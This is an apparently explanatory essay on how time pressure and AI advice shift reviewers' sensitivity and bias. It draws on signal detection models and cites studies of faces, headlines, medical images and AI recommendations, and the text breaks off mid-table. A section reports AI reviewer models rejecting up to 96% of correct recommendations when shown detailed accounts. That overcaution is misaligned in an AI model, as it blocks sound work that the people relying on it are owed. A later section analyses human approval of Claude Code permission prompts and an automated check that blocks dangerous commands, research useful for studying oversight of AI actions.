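At 2 seconds the students caught only 58% of the mismatches, while their accuracy on matched pairs hardly varied between time limits. Sensitivity was lower at 4 and 2 seconds than at 10. Missing more mismatches without rejecting more matches looks like a bias toward approval, but the statistical evidence was borderline. The p value was 0.06 for whether haste harmed accuracy on mismatches more than on matches, and 0.09 for whether the time limit affected the criterion, both above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

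Fysh and Bindemann also compared the criterion at each time limit with zero. They found a reliable leaning toward "match" at all four tighter limits but not at 10 seconds. That contrast doesn't establish that the leaning differed between limits, and the direct test found no difference, so these results don't show that haste caused the leaning. The leaning was also at least as reliable when students had 8 seconds, of which they used only about 3, as when they had 2.

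The second experiment gave 60 new students limits of 8, 6, 4 and 2 seconds, with 8% mismatches and verbal prompts such as "go faster!" for anyone who fell behind. This time, haste reduced accuracy more on mismatches than on matches. Students caught 54% of mismatches at the two tightest limits, and the rate was about 11 percentage points lower at 4 seconds than at 8. Sensitivity fell and the criterion moved toward "match" when the limit dropped from 6 to 4 seconds.

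Both measures changed, but the change in c may not mean that the students became more lenient. The time limit had no detectable effect on matched pairs, so false alarms stayed about the same. As with the weaker reviewer described earlier, when d′ falls and the false-alarm rate is constant, c rises because c = k − d′/2. Suppose students wrongly reject 28% of matched pairs at both time limits, and catch 65% of mismatches at 8 seconds and 54% at 4. Then d′ falls from 0.97 to 0.68 and c rises from 0.10 to 0.24, while k stays at 0.58.

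Narrower decision boundaries combined with a fixed head start toward "match" fit the result better than narrower boundaries alone, which would also raise false alarms. With the head start, narrowing the boundaries raises misses far more than false alarms, as in the earlier example. The students' correct "match" answers were faster than their correct "mismatch" answers, which also suggests a head start, though evidence tilted toward "match" would have the same effect.

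These estimates are rough because each student saw only three or four mismatches at each time limit. A student who caught all three would score 100%, which the usual correction lowers to 83%. Averaging over many students reduces the noise but doesn't undo this compression of high scores.

### A leaning that grows during the session

The change of criterion is much clearer when the same answers are sorted by when students gave them. The rates below are averages over students, and d′ and c are calculated from those averages.

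| Fysh and Bindemann | Misses | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, first block | 26% | 34% | 1.06 | −0.12 |
| First experiment, last block | 47% | 19% | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Second experiment, first block | 37% | 33% | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| Second experiment, last block | 46% | 24% | 0.81 | 0.30 |

Here false alarms fell as misses rose, so the students became more willing to answer "match". In the first experiment, k rose from 0.41 to 0.88. Haste didn't cause this shift, because some students had the tight time limits early and others had them late.

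*Matching Faces Against the Clock* (Bindemann, Fysh and colleagues, 2016) had already found the same drift when half of the pairs were mismatches, so the students' drift may not have come from learning that mismatches were rare. Over five blocks, the time limit per pair tightened from 10 seconds to 2 for 20 students and loosened from 2 seconds to 10 for another 20. Both groups leaned reliably toward "match" only in the last block, whether the limit was then 2 seconds or 10. In the group whose limit loosened, false alarms fell from 19% to 5% while misses stayed at 14%.

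With only the first group, the experiment would have seemed to show that deadlines make people approve. It is easy to make the same mistake when studying a working day that gets busier toward the end.

A second experiment separated the two influences by giving each of 60 students only one time limit. Accuracy was 86% with 4 seconds per pair, 85% with 2 and 76% with 1. Sensitivity was lower at 1 second than at the other limits, but the limit had no detectable effect on the criterion (p = 0.88). With 20 students per limit, the experiment could have missed a modest shift. Fysh and Bindemann later described this work as showing that time pressure strengthens the tendency to answer "match", but neither experiment found an overall effect of the time limit on the criterion.

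Nobody has established why the drift happens, though Fysh and Bindemann cite work in which it continued despite regular rest breaks. Something similar may happen to professionals. In several radiology studies, readers worked faster as the session went on, and either missed more abnormalities or raised fewer false alarms.

### True and false headlines

The most informative test of whether time pressure shifts the criterion used news headlines. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022) showed 760 Americans 32 headlines each, half of them false, laid out like Facebook posts. One group had no time limit, and the other had 6 seconds per headline. The pressure was fairly mild, since people in a pilot without a limit had taken a median of 6.9 seconds. Participants earned five pence for each correct answer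 but forfeited it if they answered late.

The time limit lowered accuracy from 72.7% to 69.6%. Discrimination, which is equivalent to d′ here, fell from 1.44 to 1.17 (95% credible interval for the fall, 0.18 to 0.34). Both groups leaned toward "false", meaning rejection, with a c of −0.39 without the limit and −0.34 with it (interval for the difference, −0.02 to 0.13). A shift toward approval much larger than 0.13 is therefore unlikely, whereas the face-matching experiment, with 20 students per limit, couldn't rule one out.

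These estimates imply that, for a headline the participant didn't recognise, the time limit raised misses from about 13% to 18% and false alarms from about 37% to 40%. This fits the drift-diffusion model, in which narrower boundaries increase both kinds of error.

People were much more likely to call a headline true if they thought they had seen it before. The time limit slightly weakened this effect, although one might expect hurried readers to rely more on familiarity. Nadarevic, Schnuerch and Stegemann (2021), in *Judging fast and slow*, likewise report that time pressure does not increase the truth effect, the tendency to believe repeated statements.

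### Do people believe first and doubt later?

Spinoza's theory of belief predicts that hurried readers will approve. He held that understanding a claim includes believing it and that any doubt comes afterwards, so someone who runs out of time to doubt a claim still believes it. Descartes held instead that people can understand a claim without believing it.

*You can't not believe everything you read* (Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone, 1993) reports three experiments that support Spinoza's view. In the first, participants acted as trial judges and read two crime reports, with true statements in black and false ones in red. The false statements made one crime look worse and the other milder. Some participants also had to watch for a particular digit among numbers moving across the screen.

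Read the Sequences, a website of essays on reasoning, describes an experiment in which people read false statements about a crime and recommended a prison sentence. Undistracted readers recommended 7.03 years when the statements made the crime look worse and 6.03 years when they excused it. Distracted readers recommended nearly twice as long a sentence when the statements made the crime look worse as when they excused it. The third experiment used time pressure instead of distraction. People again believed false information, about a college student, and used it when judging how much they liked the student.

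These experiments only loosely resemble an approve-or-reject decision. Red text marked the false statements, so readers had to remember which statements to reject rather than decide for themselves. A prison sentence also can't be scored as a hit or a false alarm, so it can't be used to calculate d′ or c.

In Gilbert and colleagues' memory test, distracted readers remembered more of the false statements as true, but their memory for true statements was no worse. Misses again rose while the false-alarm rate held steady. But Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018), in *The Power of the Truth Bias*, point out that readers were distracted only while reading the false statements, which could explain why their memory for the true ones didn't suffer.

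Pantazi and colleagues ran their own version with 74 students in Brussels. A man and a woman took turns reading the crime reports aloud, and the students knew which one was reading false statements. Half of the students also had to count forms of the French verb *avoir* ("to have") throughout. The false statements swayed judgments about as much without the counting task (a standardised effect of 0.57) as with it (0.48).

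The students were therefore biased toward belief, but distraction didn't detectably increase the bias. The same was true in another of the researchers' experiments, where true and false statements were equally common. If people are just as credulous with their full attention, rushing them may do little to increase this bias.

Plausibility also seems to affect whether people believe a statement. In *Plausibility matters*, Vorms, Harris and colleagues (2022) argue that it can't affect initial belief if people begin by accepting everything they understand. Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019), in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, repeated one of Gilbert's experiments with statements that varied in plausibility. People mistook false statements for true ones more often than true ones for false when the statements were plausible, and less often when they were implausible.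 This suggests that a hurried reviewer would be more credulous about code that looks normal than about code that looks odd.

*Fake news, fast and slow* (Bago, Rand and Pennycook, 2020) provides the best evidence for the theory's prediction in a true-or-false task. In its main experiment, 1,012 online participants each judged 16 political headlines, half of them false. About 600 participants first answered within 7 seconds while remembering a pattern of five dots. They then saw the headline again and could change their answer, with no time limit or dots to remember. The other participants answered only once, with no time limit.

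People called false headlines accurate more often in their hurried answers than in their second ones, but their belief in true headlines didn't change. Deliberation thus reduced misses without changing false alarms. People approved more headlines overall when hurried, but, as with the faces, a loss of sensitivity alone could produce this pattern.

Bago and colleagues also found more false alarms of some kinds in hurried first answers than in the answers of people who answered only once. Hurried people were less willing to accept true headlines that went against their politics.

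The dot-memory task makes it hard to say how much of this was due to haste. Sultan and colleagues used a similar time limit without a memory task, and accuracy fell equally for true and false headlines. The memory task may therefore explain some of the difference, since it could interfere with checking a headline in ways that a short deadline does not.

### Trained readers of medical images

In *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes of experts*, Trueblood, Holmes and colleagues (2018) tested 19 pathologists and 37 students on single images of white blood cells. Half the cells were blasts, which are associated with acute leukaemia. Participants had 5 seconds per image in some blocks and 1 second in others.

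| Group | d′, 5 s → 1 s | c, 5 s → 1 s |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 1.45 → 1.22 | −0.07 → −0.05 |
| Less experienced pathologists | 2.22 → 1.86 | −0.41 → −0.28 |
| Experienced pathologists | 2.73 → 2.50 | −0.16 → −0.11 |

The fall in d′ was statistically reliable only for the students. It was just as large among the pathologists, but each of their groups had only nine or ten people, so a real effect could easily have missed statistical significance. The criterion did not change reliably in any group. When Trueblood and colleagues fitted the diffusion model, both students and pathologists seemed to require less evidence under the tight limit, and neither showed a detectable starting-point bias.

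Clinical work usually takes longer than this. Trueblood and colleagues cite a study of technicians who screened slides of cells with help from an automated system. Cutting the time per slide from 5 minutes to 3.7 minutes raised false negatives from 3.8% to 7.0%, and the share of slides with abnormal findings fell from 10.4% to 8.3%.

Sokolovskaya and colleagues had five radiologists each read 12 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed and another 12 of similar difficulty at twice that speed. The radiologists made 6 major misses in 60 scans (10%) at normal speed and 16 in 60 (27%) at double speed. Four of the five did worse when hurried.

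The scans were realistic and the effect was large, but all 120 readings came from the same five radiologists, so one unusual reader could change the result considerably. In a interview, Sokolovskaya calls for a larger study at several hospitals, with a more typical mix of cases (*Increasing Speed Of Radiology Interpretations Increases Interpretation Errors*, 2015).

The figures also cover only misses, not false alarms (reports of abnormalities that weren't there). If false alarms rose, haste made the radiologists less sensitive, but if they fell, the radiologists may have become more lenient. In one experiment that hints at the second possibility, fourteen radiologists read batches of images at different speeds and made fewer false alarms under time pressure.

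### Why the leaning varies

Time pressure reduced sensitivity more consistently than it shifted the criterion. Sensitivity fell in experiments with faces, headlines and cells, and the estimate from the experiment with 760 people is fairly precise. The criterion shifted reliably with the time limit only in Fysh and Bindemann's second experiment, and that shift is hard to interpret because the false-alarm rate stayed constant.

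The rarity of mismatches could explain why that experiment's result differs from the others. Only 8% of its pairs were mismatches, whereas half of the items were flawed in the experiments by Bindemann, Sultan and Trueblood and their colleagues. If the two errors are equally bad, the formula for the best criterion predicts that haste will raise c when flawed items are rare, but not when half are flawed.

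The students' criterion was still far from the one the formula gives, though. With 8% mismatches and a d′ of 1, minimizing errors would require a c of about 2.4, but theirs averaged only 0.3 in the last block. Fysh and Bindemann found no reliable shift in their first experiment, which had almost the same prevalence. A direct test would vary prevalence and the time limit together, which none of these experiments did.

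The answer that comes easily when a person has found nothing decisive also matters. Fysh and Bindemann chose mismatched faces that resembled each other, so a quick look often reveals no difference and "match" is the natural answer. A reader who doesn't recognise a headline may find it easier to call it false. Sultan and colleagues suggest that their participants may have expected many false headlines or wanted to avoid being taken in. Code review is more like face matching in this respect, because a programmer who sees nothing wrong will usually approve the change.

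The tightness of the time limit explains the loss of sensitivity better than it explains the shift in criterion. In the experiment that gave each student a single time limit, cutting the limit from 4 seconds to 2 made almost no difference to accuracy, but cutting it from 2 to 1 lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points. The 1-second limits, the tightest in any of these experiments, did not reliably shift the criterion, while Fysh and Bindemann found a shift at 4 seconds.

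A time limit also has to be short compared with the time people would take anyway. In Bindemann and colleagues' experiments, students who had 10 seconds to compare two faces usually answered in under 2.5 seconds. Similarly, a ten-minute limit puts little pressure on a programmer who normally spends two minutes on a review, so a study that used one could easily find no effect on either measure.

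## What changes when the item or the advice comes from an AI?

When an AI assistant proposes a change, the programmer sees the assistant's answer before forming their own, so the proposal also serves as advice to approve. In most experiments on AI advice, people instead answer a question, such as whether a bone is broken, with an AI's answer in view. These experiments can be treated as approve-or-reject decisions if each piece of advice counts as an item under review. Wrong advice is then a flawed item, following it is a miss, and rejecting correct advice is a false alarm.

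### Advice and the criterion

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, showed 290 people in Britain sets of 16 words, some of them misleading, and asked whether a particular theme was present. One group had no help. Three groups saw a yes-or-no recommendation from GPT-4 that was right 70% of the time, by itself, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. The fifth group had tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation.

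Sensitivity and overall accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups, but the criterion (c) did. People who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to answer "present" than people who worked alone. Their c was lower by 0.19 with the recommendation alone, 0.21 when they also had tools for exploring the evidence, and 0.34 when they also had an explanation. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation did not differ reliably from those who worked alone.

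These signs are kept as published, with a correct "present" counted as a hit, because "present" can correspond to either approval or rejection in a review. If the theme is a claim awaiting approval, answering "present" too readily is a bias toward approval. If the theme is a flaw, it is a bias toward rejection. Both are biases toward one answer, which is different from a bias toward agreeing with the AI.

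In Benk and Miller's model, the baseline c is 1.16, a strong leaning toward "absent", so the recommendations moved people closer to neutral. Benk and Miller still call this shift a "hidden bias".

Copying the AI's answers could also have lowered c. Suppose someone with d′ = 1 and c = 1.16 copies the AI's answer on a fifth of the puzzles, and the AI errs equally often in both directions, so its own answers have a c of 0. Mixing in those answers lowers the person's c by 0.31. Copying on a tenth of the puzzles lowers it by 0.17. In both cases d′ falls by only about 0.1, which an experiment could easily miss. People may therefore have required as much evidence as before on the puzzles they worked out for themselves.

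Sorting the puzzles by the AI's recommendation would separate the two explanations. People with a lower standard of evidence would answer "present" more often whatever the AI recommended. People who copy the AI would answer "present" more often when it recommended "present" and less often when it recommended "absent".

People given the bare recommendation were fastest, at 28.9 seconds per puzzle. Those who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds, though they had more to click through. The time saved fits both explanations, since copying the recommendation and settling for less evidence are both quick.

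Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, because participants who knew more about the task had a higher d′ but not a different c. All the participants were lay people, so the "experts" were well-informed amateurs. Finding no link between knowledge and c also doesn't show that a recommendation shifts the criterion equally for everyone. That would require comparing the size of the shift in people who knew more and people who knew less.

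### A head start or tilted evidence?

In the diffusion model, advice could affect a decision in at least three ways. It could move the starting point toward the advised answer, bias the evidence toward that answer, or bring the boundaries closer together because the person feels less need to check.

As in the earlier example, a deadline has different effects in the first two cases. Suppose it moves the boundaries from 2 apart to 1 apart. If wrong advice to approve gives a fixed head start, the misses it adds rise from 11 percentage points to 35. If the advice tilts the evidence instead, the added misses fall slightly, from 11 points to 8.

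Van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) found evidence for a head start in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*. In each of two experiments, 46 people, who did not need medical training to take part, looked at X-rays and pressed a key to agree or disagree with advice such as "Fractured". The researchers attributed the advice to an AI in one block and to people in the other. The advice was right on 60–67% of trials, and a message urging participants to hurry appeared after an unpredictable delay.

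The researchers fitted the linear ballistic accumulator, a relative of the diffusion model. It gives each answer its own running total, instead of using one total between two boundaries, and the first total to reach its threshold determines the response. If "agree" has a head start, its total has less distance to cover.

Van Maanen and colleagues report such a head start for both kinds of adviser. This finding is open to some doubt because the estimated distances depended on whether the advice was correct, which participants couldn't know before they looked at the X-ray.

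| Distance to threshold with AI advice | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, correct advice | 3.90 | 3.83 |
| First experiment, wrong advice | 2.84 | 4.57 |
| Second experiment, correct advice | 4.37 | 3.01 |
| Second experiment, wrong advice | 3.03 | 4.43 |

In the second experiment, the distance to the wrong answer was always shorter, even when the wrong answer was "disagree" because the advice was correct. A general readiness to agree would have shortened the distance to "agree" in both rows. The shorter distances may instead result from fitting the model to quick errors of either kind. The answers also look balanced. Participants accepted about 16% of wrong advice and rejected about 14% of correct advice, averaged over images with and without fractures. These rates give a d′ of about 2.1 and a c close to 0.

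People took 90 milliseconds longer over AI advice than over advice from other participants, and 47 milliseconds longer than over advice from radiologists. In the model, they mostly required slightly more evidence before giving either answer when the advice came from an AI, though the second experiment supported this less clearly. So the label "AI" seems to have made people a little more careful. The experiments had no condition without advice, so we can't tell whether either kind of advice made people less careful than they would have been alone.

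### Advice as extra evidence

Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2026), in *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling*, describe a model in which advice changes how fast the totals grow. They developed it for a simulated air traffic control task in which people decide whether two aircraft will come too close. Advice can make the total for the recommended answer grow faster (excitation) or the total for the other answer grow more slowly (inhibition).

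Suppose both thresholds are 1, and the reviewer is looking at a flawed change that an AI has recommended approving. Without advice, the "reject" total grows at 2 per second and the "approve" total at 1.5, so the reviewer correctly rejects the change after 0.50 seconds. Excitation might raise the "approve" rate to 2.1, and the reviewer then wrongly approves after 0.48 seconds. Inhibition might instead lower the "reject" rate to 1.4. The reviewer again wrongly approves, but after 0.67 seconds, because the "approve" total still grows at 1.5 per second. Both effects turn a correct rejection into a miss, and only response times distinguish them.

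According to Strickland and colleagues, when an automated adviser is no better at the task than the people using it, its advice mainly makes them slower to contradict it (inhibition). When the adviser is better than they are, its advice also begins to make them quicker to agree (excitation). A programmer who trusts a capable coding assistant would probably show both effects.

Their fit to one air traffic experiment supports the general idea that advice affects the evidence rates, because leaving advice out of those rates made the model fit far worse. The support for the specific mechanisms is weaker. The evidence for inhibition was clear in blocks where people also had to watch for particular aircraft call signs, but in blocks without that task it was evenly balanced for and against it. The evidence for excitation was weak in both kinds of block.

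The same fit gave lower thresholds in blocks with advice than in blocks without. An advised person may therefore decide on less evidence of their own, as people do under time pressure. This is consistent with the extra caution that van Maanen and colleagues found, because they compared AI advice with human advice. People could be less careful with an adviser than alone, and slightly more careful with an AI adviser than with a human one.

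In *Under Pressure*, a Utrecht master's thesis, Van Rossum (2025) had 74 people judge patterns resembling QR codes, with advice from either an AI or a human. The advice was right 60% or 80% of the time, and participants worked both with enough time and under time pressure. In the fitted diffusion model, advice mainly shifted the starting point toward agreement, and this bias was stronger when the advice was more accurate and when time was short.

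Part of the effect of pressure may come from how the starting point is measured. Researchers often express it as a fraction of the distance between the boundaries. For a fixed head start, that fraction rises as the boundaries move closer together, even if the person trusts the advice as much as before.

People treated AI and human advisers differently. With enough time, they tended to go against the AI that was right 60% of the time, even though its advice was better than chance. Time pressure reduced this aversion but did not increase reliance on the AI that was right 80% of the time. With human advisers, time pressure increased agreement only when the advice was highly accurate. Each participant had only one kind of adviser, so these comparisons are between two fairly small groups and need to be repeated with more people.

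Choosing an adviser may work differently from accepting its advice. *A race to belief* (Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, 2025) asked 102 Colombian students whether they would consult an AI or a person in 30 imagined situations. The students preferred the AI for factual questions and people for social ones. In the fitted model, these preferences appeared in the drift rate, and the starting point was close to midway between the two choices. But the students never received advice, so the experiment can't show how they would have weighed it.

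### How much wrong advice is it reasonable to accept?

Accepting more wrong advice under time pressure isn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose a person wants to give as many correct answers as possible and knows how often the adviser is right. The adviser's record sets the starting point, in the same way as the prevalence of flaws did earlier. With a drift rate of 1, advice that is right 60% of the time is worth a head start of 0.2, and advice that is right 80% of the time is worth 0.7. The diffusion model then gives these shares of wrong answers on the items where the advice is wrong:

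| Adviser | Unhurried (wants to be 88% sure) | Hurried (wants to be 73% sure) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 27% |
| Right 60% of the time | 19% | 48% |
| Right 80% of the time | 53% | 100% |

The hurried person with the better adviser follows every recommendation without looking at the item, because 80% confidence is already more than they require. They get 80% of answers right, compared with 73% without advice. To judge whether people trust an AI too much, we therefore have to compare the number of wrong recommendations they accept with how much the advice helps when it is correct.

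The calculation treats both kinds of error as equally bad. It also assumes that the person knows the adviser's record and that the adviser's errors are unrelated to the person's own. If an AI mostly errs on items that people also find hard, its advice is less useful than its record suggests, because it tends to be wrong when the person most needs help.

### Does time pressure increase the following of wrong advice?

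Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 pathology specialists, most with over 15 years of experience. The specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images. Two weeks later, they estimated the same images again with an AI's prediction in view. In each round, half the images came with a 10-second countdown.

The specialists gave percentages, so the researchers converted each estimate into a two-way decision by checking whether it was on the correct side of 25%, a level that matters for DNA sequencing. They counted automation bias when a specialist's estimate was on the correct side without the AI but moved to the wrong side with it, and the AI's prediction was also on the wrong side. This happened in 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, or 7%. The 560 include images on which the AI was right, so the rate was higher than 7%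 among cases where its advice was wrong. In another 29 cases, specialists moved from the wrong side to the correct one when the AI's prediction was correct.

The count was 19 of 280 estimates both with and without the countdown, but this isn't strong evidence that time pressure has no effect. Treating all the estimates as independent overstates their precision, and even then the true difference could plausibly be as much as 4 percentage points in either direction, which would allow a rise from 7% to 11%.

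The errors did seem to be larger with the countdown. The final estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points in the 19 cases with the countdown and 19 points in the 19 cases without it. But the individual errors varied so much that a gap of this size could easily arise by chance, and Rosbach and colleagues present it only as a description of their data.

A measure that uses nearly all the estimates gives a more reliable result. On a scale from 0 for ignoring the AI to 1 for adopting its prediction, average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). Relying more on the AI could be sensible, since the specialists' unaided estimates were less accurate when they had to hurry. Their estimates were off by an average of 12.2 points with both the AI and the countdown, compared with 13.6 with neither.

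It is hard to tell how many of the changed answers the AI caused, because no group estimated the images twice without AI. People who repeat a difficult estimate after two weeks sometimes give a different answer anyway, and an estimate close to the 25% threshold can easily cross it. This ordinary inconsistency probably accounts for some of the 38 harmful changes and some of the 29 helpful ones.

Other experiments give mixed results. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues asked people to choose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying a list of rules to the aliens' symptoms. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a valid but inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%. The researchers defined overreliance as giving the AI's answer when it was wrong or inferior.

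In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Among those who saw the recommendation together with the puzzle, overreliance was 51% without timers and 56% with them. This difference was not statistically reliable (p = 0.13), but people who had worked with timers stayed fast after the timers were removed, so the untimed blocks were a flawed comparison.

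The second experiment avoided this problem by giving each of 316 people either timers throughout or none at all. The timers turned red after the suggested one minute per puzzle, with no penalty for going over. Even so, people averaged 41 seconds per puzzle with timers, compared with 76 without. Among people who saw the recommendation with the puzzle, overreliance was 59% with timers and 41% without (p = 0.008).

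Hurried people followed more bad advice, but having the advice still prevented most of the drop in score that came with hurrying. With half a point given for an inferior medicine, people who had the recommendation from the start scored 77% without the timers and 74% with them. Scores for people without AI fell from 66% to 51%.

Overreliance corresponds to the miss rate. Swaroop and colleagues don't report the false-alarm rate, which is how often people refused the AI's recommendation when it was the best medicine. Without it, we can't tell whether the timers made people more inclined to agree, less able to spot bad advice, or both.

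Whether people answer before seeing the AI's recommendation also seems to matter. Among participants who had to answer first and could then change their answer, overreliance rose less under time pressure, from 36% to 44%. Swaroop and colleagues also cite work by Cao and colleagues in which people answered first and usually relied less on the AI when they had less time to revise. A plausible explanation is that people who are short of time tend to stay with whichever answer came first, whether it was the AI's or their own.

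This could help explain why earlier findings conflict. Rosbach and colleagues cite Rice and colleagues (2008), who found that people depended more on automation under time constraints, and Rieger and Manzey (2022), who found that they depended on it less in time-critical situations. A programmer reviewing an AI's change nearly always sees the AI's answer first, so the second experiment with the aliens is probably the closest match. But its participants could check every recommendation against rules on the screen, while a programmer may have no quick way to verify a change.

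### Fewer people say "I don't know"

An unsure reviewer can sometimes ask a colleague or run another test instead of approving or rejecting. AI advice may make people less likely to do so. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong.

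In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. When the experiment was repeated with wrong answers prepared in advance, the rates were 44% and 3%. In the last experiment, the advice appeared without anyone asking for it, and the rate fell from 35% to 1%.

Financial incentives helped only a little. In one experiment, some people gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Under these rules, answering makes money on average only if the person is more than 50% likely to be right. People with access to the AI still declined only 2% of the questions and got 17% right, which works out to a loss of about 6 cents per question, compared with no loss if they had declined them all.

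Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that AI may change the threshold at which people decide they know enough to answer. In signal detection terms, a reviewer who can say "not sure" has two cut-offs. They approve items below the lower one, reject items above the upper one and say "not sure" in between. With d′ = 1 and cut-offs half a standard deviation either side of the midpoint, the reviewer is unsure about 34% of items. AI advice could reduce this share by moving the cut-offs closer together. It could also leave the cut-offs in place but add enough apparent evidence to move most items outside them.

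Confidence helps to separate these explanations. If the cut-offs had moved closer together, people would have answered questions they had doubts about, and their average confidence in their answers should have fallen. In the experiment that measured confidence, the average without payments rose from 30 to 76 when AI was available. Participants seem to have treated the AI's answers as good evidence, so their threshold for answering may not have changed much.

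That also makes their behaviour more understandable. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people can't have been delegating sensibly, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants had no obvious way to know that the researchers had picked questions on which the AI fails. Someone used to AI answers being mostly right would reasonably expect the same here. The experiments show that people don't notice when they have reached the kind of question an AI tends to get wrong, which is a serious problem for a reviewer even if each decision to trust the AI was reasonable.

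None of these five experiments varied time pressure. Marcoccia and colleagues describe related work by Shaw and Nave (2026), in which people who consulted an AI that erred became less accurate but more confident. Neither time pressure nor incentives eliminated that pattern.

### AI reviewers that reject too much

Organisations increasingly have one AI model check the work of another, and the checking model can have the opposite bias. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave five AI models 19 tasks in which an assistant recommended a restaurant that was supposed to meet several requirements, such as a low price and good service. Each recommendation was either correct or broke exactly one requirement. When it broke one, the models could always see a customer review that revealed the problem. As before, a hit means rejecting a flawed recommendation.

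The recommendation came either with no account of how the assistant had reached it or with one of three accounts, which ranged from a four-step summary to a detailed walkthrough. In the walkthrough, the assistant claimed to have double-checked the requirement that a flawed recommendation broke. A human reader in a hurry might well take such a claim as a reason to approve.

All five AI reviewers still rejected nearly every incorrect recommendation, with hit rates between 99% and 100%, and 98% of those rejections named the requirement that the restaurant actually failed. But false alarms rose as the accounts became more elaborate, from 58% to 96% in the most affected model. Across all five models, each step up in detail raised the odds of rejecting a correct recommendation by about 44%. Chen and colleagues report that the effect followed the amount of checking claimed in the account, and that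 length alone didn't explain it.

They interpret the result as a shift of criterion toward rejection. This is plausible, but near-perfect hit rates make it hard to confirm, just as near-zero false-alarm rates did in the vigilance studies. If the most affected model had a hit rate of 99% throughout, its measured d′ would fall from 2.1 to 0.6 as its false alarms rose, which looks like a large loss of sensitivity. But if its sensitivity had stayed at 2.1, its hit rate would have risen to 99.995%. Each combination of model, account and labelling included only 57 flawed recommendations, far too few to distinguish a hit rate of 99% from one of 99.995%.

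In half of the trials, the customer reviews had no labels to show which restaurant they described. The models cited this problem in about 60% of their false alarms in those trials. Adding the labels sharply reduced false alarms, but the affected models still rejected some correct recommendations, and did so more often when the accounts were more detailed. They seem to have treated a claim they couldn't confirm as a sign that something was wrong. In this they resemble the programmer described earlier who approves a change only after finding proof that it works.

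The effect was concentrated in three models released for anyone to run. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 barely changed. So not all AI reviewers lean toward rejection, and a team that uses one would have to measure its false alarms on sound items.

An AI reviewer that catches every flawed change is of little use if it also rejects nearly all the sound ones. If 30 of 1,000 changes are flawed, a reviewer that catches all 30 but rejects 96% of the sound ones rejects 961 changes, of which about 3% are flawed. A programmer who checked those rejections would find flaws at about the same rate as in the original 1,000 changes.

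## What do records of real approvals of AI actions show?

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, can ask the user for permission before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans the assistant presents.

Anthropic published these figures to argue for replacing most of the prompts with its own automated check, called auto mode. The company says such a high approval rate suggests many users are clicking by reflex, which may well be true, but the rate alone isn't enough to show it.

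### What an approval rate leaves open

If 3% of prompts ask for something the user should refuse, a perfect reviewer approves 97% of prompts. A reviewer who rejects 3% at random without reading them also approves 97%. The perfect reviewer has a hit rate of 100% and no false alarms, while the random one has a rate of 3% for both, and so a d′ of 0. Telling them apart requires knowing which prompts should have been refused, and ordinary usage records don't contain that information.

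The figure for plans shows that users don't accept everything the assistant proposes. But a safe plan may still not be what the user wanted, so plans probably deserve rejection far more often than single commands do. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, because the assistant hasn't built anything yet. So users could produce these two rates even if they gave plans and commands equal attention.

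The prompts people see are also a selected set. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. These settings remove from the count many routine commands and many decisions by the users least inclined to read prompts. Both effects should lower the measured approval rate, so 97% probably understates users' overall readiness to let commands run.

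Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* earlier reported a 93% approval rate, so the share of rejected prompts has since more than halved. This could be because users have become less careful, or because the assistant has improved and proposes fewer commands worth refusing.

### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic also ran a study in which it knew which prompt was flawed. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

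Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) caught the command. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of commands early in a session, but about 5% of those after 50 or more other prompts.

It is hard to say how well these rates apply to programmers at work. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a deleted database would hardly have affected them, and leniency makes sense when flaws are rare and missing one does little harm. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual.

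The overall rate is also ambiguous because each tester saw only one planted command. One tester in seven may have read every prompt, or all of them may have read one prompt in seven. A second planted command would have distinguished these cases, because in the first case mostly the same testers would have caught both commands.

The 17% and 5% rates come from different testers. Only testers who got through more than 50 prompts could meet the command late, and they may have clicked faster than the others from the start. Anthropic doesn't report how the software chose when to show the command, so part of the fall could reflect who those testers were rather than how long they had been working.

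### Two readings of the decline

Anthropic doesn't report the testers' false-alarm rate, the share of safe commands they rejected. Without it, we can't tell whether the testers became worse at recognising danger or more willing to approve. We can substitute the 3% rejection rate from ordinary use to show how much the answer depends on the false-alarm rate.

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
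| Early in the session | 17% | 3% | 0.93 | 1.42 |
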